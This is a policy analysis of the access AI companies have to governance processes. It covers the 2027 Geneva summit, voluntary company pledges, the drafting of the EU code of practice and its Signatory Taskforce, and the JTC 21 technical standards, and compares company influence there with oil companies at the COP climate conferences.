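Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The main event will cost an estimated 6 million Swiss francs. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Before the New Delhi summit, the Council already expected to pay for a summit in Geneva from existing budgets, third-party contributions and sponsorship.

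The promise covers money but not other kinds of access. The announcement doesn't name any sponsors, explain how the government will prevent them from influencing the agenda, or specify who will be admitted to which sessions.

Preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit have so far mixed open and closed formats. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026, with participants from government, industry, academia and civil society, and an open call for written contributions. The Swiss communications office has since announced "Road to Geneva" consultations, which will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society (BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Alanoca and Okolo worry that visas and the cost of staying in Geneva will keep many people away. These obstacles would affect a large company less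 than a small campaign group from Africa or Asia.

### Companies as signatories

A company formally attends a COP as somebody else's nominee, and the Parties make the decisions. AI summit hosts invite companies in their own right, and in Seoul and New Delhi the hosts announced the companies' pledges as part of the summit's result. This gives a company leverage that an oil company doesn't get from a COP badge, because a host that wants famous signatories has to offer a text they are willing to sign.

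A COP host has also put company pledges next to promises by states, so the contrast with the AI summits is weaker than it looks. At COP28 the Emirati presidency and Saudi Arabia launched the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter with 50 companies that together produced over 40% of the world's oil, according to the presidency's press release (Zawya's *Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter launched to accelerate climate action*). More than 60% of the signatories were national oil companies such as Aramco and Adnoc, and ExxonMobil and BP signed too. The presidency made the charter part of a larger package, the Global Decarbonisation Accelerator. Argus Media's *Cop* reports that it launched this package on the day 117 countries agreed to triple renewable energy capacity.

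The charter's list of signatories has since grown, much as the Seoul list did. After PetroChina joined, the signatories accounted for more than 42% of world oil production, according to AAP's *PetroChina signs on to the Oil & Gas Decarbonization Charter* (2024), a press release. The International Energy Agency's *What did COP28 mean for methane* estimated that the charter could cut methane emissions by nearly 20 million tonnes, but said that such pledges needed verification and accountability. Over 320 civil society organisations rejected the charter, accusing the companies of pretending that cleaning up their operations is enough while they approve new oil and gas projects (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 320 civil society organisations denounce voluntary pledge*).

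The oil companies' pledge to cut methane leaks makes oil production cleaner, but most of the harm comes from burning the oil. The AI companies' pledge in Seoul covers the product itself and includes a promise to give up a model whose risks they couldn't contain. A comparable promise from an oil company would be to leave a field undeveloped if its emissions passed a set limit. The AI pledge is therefore more demanding on paper, though each AI company sets its own limit.

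The AI summits also depend more on company signatures than the climate conferences do. COP28 would have produced its decision on moving away from fossil fuels even if no oil company had signed anything, because the Parties negotiated that decision separately. Governments at the Seoul summit also made their own agreements, but the summit could not make rules for developers, so any promise about how a developer would handle a dangerous model had to come from the developer.

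In Seoul and New Delhi, governments and companies had signed separate documents. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same document as President Trump, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

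The accord has four layers of control: technical safeguards within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards and best practices themselves, which gives them a larger role than signing a finished text would.

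The accord is an imperfect comparison because it is an agreement with one government, not the outcome of an international summit. It mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

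## What access did AI companies have to the drafting of the EU code of practice?

The companies that build general-purpose AI models met the drafters of the EU code of practice in separate workshops. Publishers, campaign groups and academics mostly met the drafters in large online meetings, which the companies could also attend. The European Commission announced this arrangement, which follows a distinction in the AI Act.

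### What the law allows

Article 56 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to take part in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". The European Commission's *Recital 116* page reproduces similar wording from the Act's preamble: all providers "could be invited to participate", while the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with" civil society organisations and others.

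The law treats providers as participants and everyone else as helpers, but it didn't require the AI Office to hold separate workshops for providers, or even to invite anyone. No EU legislation sets out how to develop a code of practice, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The AI Office could therefore have offered every group the same kind of meeting.

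### The drafting, step by step

In the summer of 2024 the European Commission (2024) invited applications to take part in the drafting from model providers, "downstream" companies that build products on other firms' models, civil society and rightsholders' organisations, academics and other independent experts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, which the AI Office held online on 30 September. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400. The attendance figure presumably includes individual academics and several people from some organisations.

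The participants split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most advanced models might pose. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to their opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests".

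Most of the dates below come from the timeline on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, as it stood in late March 2025. The Commission called the timeline tentative.

| Date | Step | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | All participants |
| 23 October | First provider workshop | Model providers |
| 14 November | First draft | |
| 18–22 November | Working groups and plenary | All participants |
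| 19 December | Second draft | |
| Week of 13 January 2025 | Working groups | All participants |
| Week of 20 January | Provider workshops | Model providers |
| 27 January | Summary plenary | All participants |
| 11 March | Third draft | |
| Week of 17 March | Working groups | All participants |
| Week of 24 March | Fourth round of provider workshops | Model providers |
| 28 March | Summary plenary | All participants |
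| 30 March | Deadline for written comments | All participants |
| 10 July | Final code | |

AI providers met the chairs at a workshop before the first draft was written. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the chairs based the draft on that workshop and on a public consultation. The consultation drew 427 written submissions, so others could also influence the draft, but the working groups did not discuss the text until the week after it was published. A first draft tends to fix a document's structure and the subjects it covers, and later comments mostly deal with what is already there.

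By late March 2025 the providers were also on their fourth round of workshops, while the working groups had met three times. In January and March the workshops came a week after the working groups, so a provider could hear other participants' objections in a working group and then answer them in private with the chairs. The other participants had no comparable chance to answer the providers.

Much less is known about the last stage. After the March comments, the chairs worked on the final version in private. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May, and the code came out in July. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. This would have been a bigger advantage than the workshops, because those companies could have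 objected to wording that nobody else outside the process had seen. Their article is an opinion piece in favour of a strict code. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission in the final months of the process. The experts said this problem began around the time of the third draft. Their complaint gives some support to the general picture, but it does not confirm that companies saw a later text.

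### Workshops for some, Slido for others

The two channels differed in several ways, according to the Commission's announcements and Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation.

| | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the chairs | Workshops of their own, plus the working groups and plenaries | Working groups and plenaries; one workshop for civil society after the third draft |
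| How they took part | Direct discussion, with guiding questions from the chairs | Questions sent in advance through an app called Slido, where others could vote for them; no chat function; no way to unmute themselves |
| Written comments | Yes | Yes |
| Record of the provider workshops | They were in the room | High-level minutes promised, but reportedly never sent |

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) confirms that the Commission held workshops for providers so that, as the code's main addressees, they could "discuss directly with the Chairs and Vice-Chairs" during the drafting. Most of the information about other participants' experience comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, whose evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

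Two participants described the meetings to the investigators on the record. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, said there was no chat function and participants could react to speakers only with emojis. She also said that civil society got a single workshop at the end, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, said she had asked for a list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that she and a colleague spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory.

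According to unnamed sources, the AI Office never distributed the workshop minutes and sometimes avoided controversial questions, even though it would normally consider the ten most popular ones. Corporate Europe Observatory reports, without citing a source, that participants could not unmute themselves.

Participants could apply for a speaking slot, since Corporate Europe Observatory also complains that the deadline for applying could fall before the document to be discussed had arrived. The Commission says participants could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks. People outside the industry could probably speak if they had booked a slot, but could not join the discussion spontaneously. A rule like this is hard to avoid in an online meeting with hundreds of people. A workshop with a few dozen companies allows a back-and-forth conversation, and the AI Office offered that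 format regularly only to those companies.

If the unnamed sources are right, the missing minutes are a more serious failing, because the Commission promised in October 2024 to make them available to all plenary participants. By March 2025 the Commission said on its page only that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions". The minutes would have been of limited use anyway, because the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A publisher could have learned from the minutes that providers objected to a copyright measure, but not which providers.

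Everyone formally had the same right to comment in writing, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. But civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the entire process, and the third draft reached them nearly a month late and without notice, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Participants then had 19 days to comment. An unnamed source at a non-profit organisation said that the big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. That may be an exaggeration, but a company with a large policy team can read a long draft faster than a writers' association can.

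The Commission's published timeline and announcements show that providers had more meetings with the drafters, first met them before there was a draft, and could discuss the text in a smaller group. The central complaint therefore doesn't depend on any unnamed source.

### What Google and the Commission said

Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. By head count, this is correct. The reported list of firms invited to the provider workshops included European firms such as France's Mistral AI, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of it. That implies a total of a little over 30 firms, out of nearly 400 organisations.

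But participants did not vote, so a majority of them could not outvote the providers. Influence depended on whether the chairs listened, and a company with its own workshops had a better chance of being heard than one of several hundred organisations on a video call. Google's head count is therefore as poor a guide to access as the climate campaigners' totals for the COPs.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had been able to take part on equal terms, "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe the provider workshops as something companies received in addition to the plenary. Regnier may have meant only the channels open to everyone.

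The reason the Commission gave when it announced the workshops was a better defence. The code tells providers how to test and document their models, so the drafters needed to know what was feasible. This justifies meeting the providers separately, but not making other groups wait until after the third draft for a workshop. Rightsholders know how hard it is to find out whether a company has trained a model on their books, and downstream companies know what information they need from a model's developer.

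The chairs seem to have recognized the problem. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society groups and downstream companies to make exchanges "even more targeted". In the draft, the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, that the feedback had led to substantial changes, and that they needed more time for consultation.

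Some participants took a milder view than Corporate Europe Observatory. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the Observatory's investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" in which the AI Office included civil society, which the AI Act had not made mandatory, and gave the model providers direct access. He is right about the Act, and the AI Office could probably have lawfully drafted the code with only providers and national authorities, which would have given civil society less say. However, the Act did not require the provider workshops either, and there is no public evidence that providers demanded them as a condition of everyone else's participation.

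Torchio and Goodger also conclude that the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully, despite the later decline in transparency. They cite Corporate Europe Observatory for the claim that companies had privileged access, so their brief does not independently confirm it. They thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, both of which took part in the public debate about the code.

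### The power not to sign

The providers also had leverage outside the workshops, because they could refuse to sign the code. An unnamed civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". The representative said the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

In early 2025, while the chairs were still drafting the code, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign it without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. They would prefer to treat the code as a technical compliance tool, which can be good even if a particular company rejects it.

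Civil society groups could also walk out, but this had a very different effect from a company leaving. Meta's departure would have deprived the code of one of the most important companies it was written for, whereas a campaign group's departure removed a critic. When the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left, the drafting carried on. A representative of another civil society organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it stayed because, although taking part might lend the code legitimacy, leaving might let the code's minimum requirements fall further.

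The companies' position was still weaker than it looked, because the AI Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign the code. The Commission could also proceed without them. It noted in its call for chairs and vice-chairs (European Commission, 2024) that it could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, and that it could issue common rules if no adequate code was ready in time. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to use this power, if necessary with a stricter text than the one under discussion.

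The Commission had reasons to want companies to sign the code. Writing its own rules would have taken time, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. The United States was also pressing it to go easier on the companies, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Kroet that the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter objecting to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already promised at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". That promise would have made it awkward to impose a stricter text on companies that had called the draft too burdensome.

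Providers also tried to influence the code outside the workshops. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers on the draft to member states, which had a say on the finished code through the AI Board. Similarly, the surest way to gain influence at a COP is to persuade a government.

The European Commission offered companies advantages for signing the code. Signatories can prove compliance more easily, but a provider loses this advantage for any chapter it opts out of, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Torchio and Goodger add that the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories releasing new models and a more lenient approach to fines. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign.

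### Who signed and who refused

When the Commission published the code, Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", and on that basis invited all providers to sign (AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Most of the best-known Western developers did. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page contained 21 signatories:

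- large US companies: Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft
- leading model developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI
- 13 others, among them Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025, eight days after its publication. Apple and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, are not on the list of signatories either, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta, Apple and Hugging Face, all based in the US, were reportedly invited to the provider workshops. The AI Office had asked for no commitment in return for a place, so a company could discuss the drafts with the chairs and then decline to sign the code.

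The number of signatories seems to have fallen. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, reported 29 signatories in February 2026. The Commission doesn't explain the difference on its page, and warns only that new signatures may take time to appear.

The AI Office can enforce the duties for general-purpose models even against companies that refuse to sign the code. It gained this power on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If such requests turn out to be more demanding for companies that have not signed, the threat not to sign will give companies less influence over revisions of the code. They will still be able to make the threat, because the third draft provided that signatories would have to sign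 any update.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that sign the code can continue to discuss it with the regulator. On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories may join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Civil society organisations and rightsholders cannot be members, though the Taskforce may ask outsiders for their views.

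The Taskforce cannot change the code. Its members exchange views on how to apply the commitments, discuss new research and technical developments, and hear what the AI Office expects of them. They may also comment on guidance documents, in addition to any formal public consultation. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the Office or the members can ask for more. By July 2026 the Taskforce had met four times.

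These meetings matter because much of the code needs interpretation. On 17 July 2026 the Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies include in their safety frameworks. These clauses cover cases where a provider considers going further with its own model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told the companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. How much protection the safety chapter gives could depend on what counts as exceptional. At the same meeting the Office went through what signatories must tell rightsholders about the web crawlers that collect training data, a subject on which writers and publishers would have had strong views.

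The AI Office has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum, and has promised to register meetings and issue high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. It published its report on the July meeting 17 days later, on 3 August (Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*). It promised less for the provider workshops, whose minutes were meant only for participants in the drafting. But the promise for the Taskforce, as Werner describes it, does not cover documents that companies submit, so the public can learn which subjects came up and what the Office said about them, but not what each company asked for.

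## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

The code of practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on harmonised standards from JTC 21, the joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies send experts to the working groups that draft the text, rather than meeting in separate workshops, and they can also join the national bodies that vote on it.

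### Why a standard can matter more than a declaration

A summit declaration has no legal force, but a company that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, restated in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, this presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Authorities must assume that a high-risk system meets those requirements unless someone shows otherwise. *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's January 2025 investigation of JTC 21, reports that companies also carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk systems. A company could therefore put such a system on the market before any outsider has examined it.

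The committee also has to settle questions that the Act leaves open. Under Article 9, any risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the article sets no level. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, and no laboratory test can show how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable.

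Standards tend to prescribe a process more than an outcome, as Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told the investigators. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, warned that a company can complete every step for detecting bias and still sell a harmful system.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It revised the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each national body can run a "mirror committee" on AI, in which companies and other organisations work out the country's position.

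| Step | Who acts | How a company can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a standard | European Commission | By lobbying the Commission |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's five working groups, appointed by national bodies | By putting forward staff or consultants as experts |
| National position | Mirror committees | By joining the national body in each country where it has an office |
| Public enquiry | National bodies comment and vote | Through the mirror committees, or by commenting like anyone else |
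| Formal Vote | National bodies, with weighted votes | Through the mirror committees |
| Assessment and publication in the Official Journal | European Commission | No formal role |
| Later objection | European Parliament or a member state | By persuading a government or members of parliament |

A company probably has its best chance to influence a standard at the drafting stage. Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country, and they decide by consensus. Shrishak said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can offer it as a starting point. The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

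European Commission officials follow the drafting closely. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff sat in JTC 21 as observers. They don't vote or draft, but they explain the law to the experts. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission later reviewed the cybersecurity draft as well, and the drafters began a thorough rewrite.

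The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess drafts of some earlier standards. EY works for several companies in the industry and has people in JTC 21. The Commission confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that EY would not assess the AI standards, and has assigned the work to its own staff.

### Counting a committee without a public list

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list. The investigators therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others clearly described there as involved, and a few whom they found through conference profiles and similar pages. This gave them 143 people:

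- 54 from corporations
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from universities and think tanks
- 13 from civil society
- 29 others

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the sample. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for US companies, which was about as many as represented civil society. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei had four each. Business had a large presence, but the count alone does not support the claim in Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the investigation, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), that Big Tech is "in the driving seat".

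The investigators acknowledged that their list was incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone's membership. They saw "no reason to assume a bias in the self-reporting", but there are reasons to expect one. A consultant who advises companies on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a place on the committee, while a civil servant gains little by mentioning it, which would make the business share look too high. A company may also ask its staff not to mention their role, which would make the share look too low. Nobody outside the committee can tell which effect is larger.

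The Commission told the investigators that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and the investigators classified everyone correctly, the true share of experts from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the 57 missing experts belonged to either group) to 68% (if all of them did). With a larger committee, the range would be wider. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports that more than 300 experts attended a plenary meeting in May 2025.

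The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different figure, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited a March 2025 survey in which a JTC 21 group that works on inclusiveness asked the experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented (ETUC 2025). The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not give a response rate. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

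The two counts may disagree less than they seem to, because many consultants could reasonably have described themselves as independent. Moving all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample out of the business group brings the non-business group to 62%. Whether business has a majority on JTC 21 may thus depend on how one classifies consultants, and the published figures do not show whom those consultants work for.

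### What the participants may reveal

The Commission doesn't know who employs the experts either. It told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Since 2023, the UN climate conferences have required participants to state whom they represent, so an outsider can learn more about the affiliations of an oil company's staff at a COP than the Commission can learn about the experts' affiliations from JTC 21's records.

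The committee's code of conduct adds to the secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies this only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with prior consent. That is closer to the Chatham House rule in the code of practice workshops than to a complete ban on naming members. But one participant, a source at a non-profit, told the investigators that the confidentiality rules were so broad that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

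A separate rule restricts working documents to the participating organisations. CEN and CENELEC say they have made more effort than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Readers of the newsletter can learn which drafts are late and when comments close, but not who proposed a particular clause.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In a letter dated 30 April 2026, which appears in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, praised the Commission's detailed answers but said important issues remained, particularly access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards,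 but has not decided whether this extends to such documents. In late November, the Ombudsman asked for more disclosure in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### One company in several countries

A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. According to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, a company that pays the membership fee can then ask for a place in the national delegation. A small German firm might send one person to DIN, while Google can send people to several national bodies to make the same point in each.

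Agreement can look broader than it is when experts from different countries work for the same company. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, and said "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. These are recollections, and there are no public minutes to check them against. But the membership rules make this possible, and it matters more in a committee that works by consensus, because the person running the meeting has to judge how widely a view is held.

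Some countries publish the membership of their mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom (whose standards body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC) and 58% in the Netherlands. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Membership lists may overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed its work and at most five wrote standards.

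Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The company also co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, so Microsoft did not control the three countries' votes. The role still gives some influence, since a delegate can choose how strongly to defend a position or when to ask an awkward question.

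Consultants make it harder to see whose interests an expert represents. Deloitte and EY each have several people in JTC 21 and do not have to declare their clients. In meetings, participants hear only an expert's name and country. Some of the investigators' sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. The investigation documents no specific case, and one would be hard to find while clients can stay secret.

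An oil company can collect COP badges from several governments and associations, but it still has to persuade each government separately. A technology company can sit on several of the committees that decide national positions, which gives it a more direct route to a country's vote than a COP badge does.

### A place at the table without a vote

EU law gives certain public-interest groups a right to take part in standard-setting. Regulation 1025/2012 lists the criteria in its third annex, so the groups that qualify are known as "Annex III organisations". There are four:

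| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

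The grants cover all of an organisation's standards work, not just AI. A 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU money mostly offset the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said gathering feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. The non-profit source had needed nine months just to get access to documents.

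Annex III organisations have the same rights as other experts in the working groups (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). They cannot vote, but they can comment during the public enquiry and the Formal Vote. They alone can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, and all voters see that opinion while the ballot is open.

Companies cannot vote directly either, because only the national bodies do. Civil society groups are at a disadvantage in the mirror committees, where companies have far more people. Civil society groups can join these committees too, and representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 as members of their national delegations. But joining several national bodies takes more money and staff time than most such groups can spare.

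Big Tech does not appear to have sole control over the standards written in JTC 21. The committee's biggest known dispute was over a draft written by a working group that Small Business Standards leads, and the leader of a working group decides when the group has reached consensus.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards from ISO and IEC instead of writing their own. In a December 2023 report, they put the share of direct adoptions at 35% for CEN and 81% for CENELEC. Their agreements with ISO and IEC give international standards priority where those standards meet European requirements. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, is reportedly even more dominated by large companies, and an executive of Huawei's research arm chaired it.

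In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee edited it and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies and others in the US pushed to use it as the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Companies that sell worldwide had a reason to want this, since they could have followed a single standard in Europe and elsewhere.

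Other experts objected. Hallensleben explained that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act covers products. International standards also contain many recommendations, which a company may ignore, while a harmonised standard needs requirements that an assessor can check.

The most serious objection concerned the definition of risk. In the international standard, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company sells software that unfairly rejects older job applicants. Under the standard's definition, the company would consider possible lawsuits and lost customers, and could weigh them against the profit from the software. Under the Act's definition, it would have to consider the harm to the applicants even if it never cost the company anything. The anonymous expert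 said that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the issue came up in JTC 21.

The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the AI Act and depart from the rest. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in 2024 JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's.

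JTC 21 instead wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286. It went to public enquiry in late 2025, and the Commission has since published its reference in the Official Journal, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 through a separate procedure for adoption as a European standard, but following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption of conformity with Article 17.

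The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lost on the main point, despite their numbers and their head start at the international level. They may still have gained something, because the line-by-line method let JTC 21 keep parts of the international text, and the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies had caused delays on purpose, to keep the work at the global level. There is no direct evidence of this, and there are simpler explanations. At the plenary in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A presentation to the Council of the EU mentioned the difficulty of the subject and the many experts new to drafting standards.

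### The Commission's case for industry experts

The Commission defends industry's central role in JTC 21. It told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build and test AI systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It has also said that civil society has clearly more experts in this committee than in standards work for other safety laws.

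This defence holds for the technical parts of a standard. But the experts in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also had to decide whether a company may weigh harm to job applicants against its own profit, and engineers at Microsoft have no special knowledge of that question. The need for industry experts also does not explain why the committee keeps no record of their employers.

### Where JTC 21 stands in late 2026

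The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, and the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to give JTC 21 more time (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026)). By July 2026 the quality management standard was out, but those on risk management, bias, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)).

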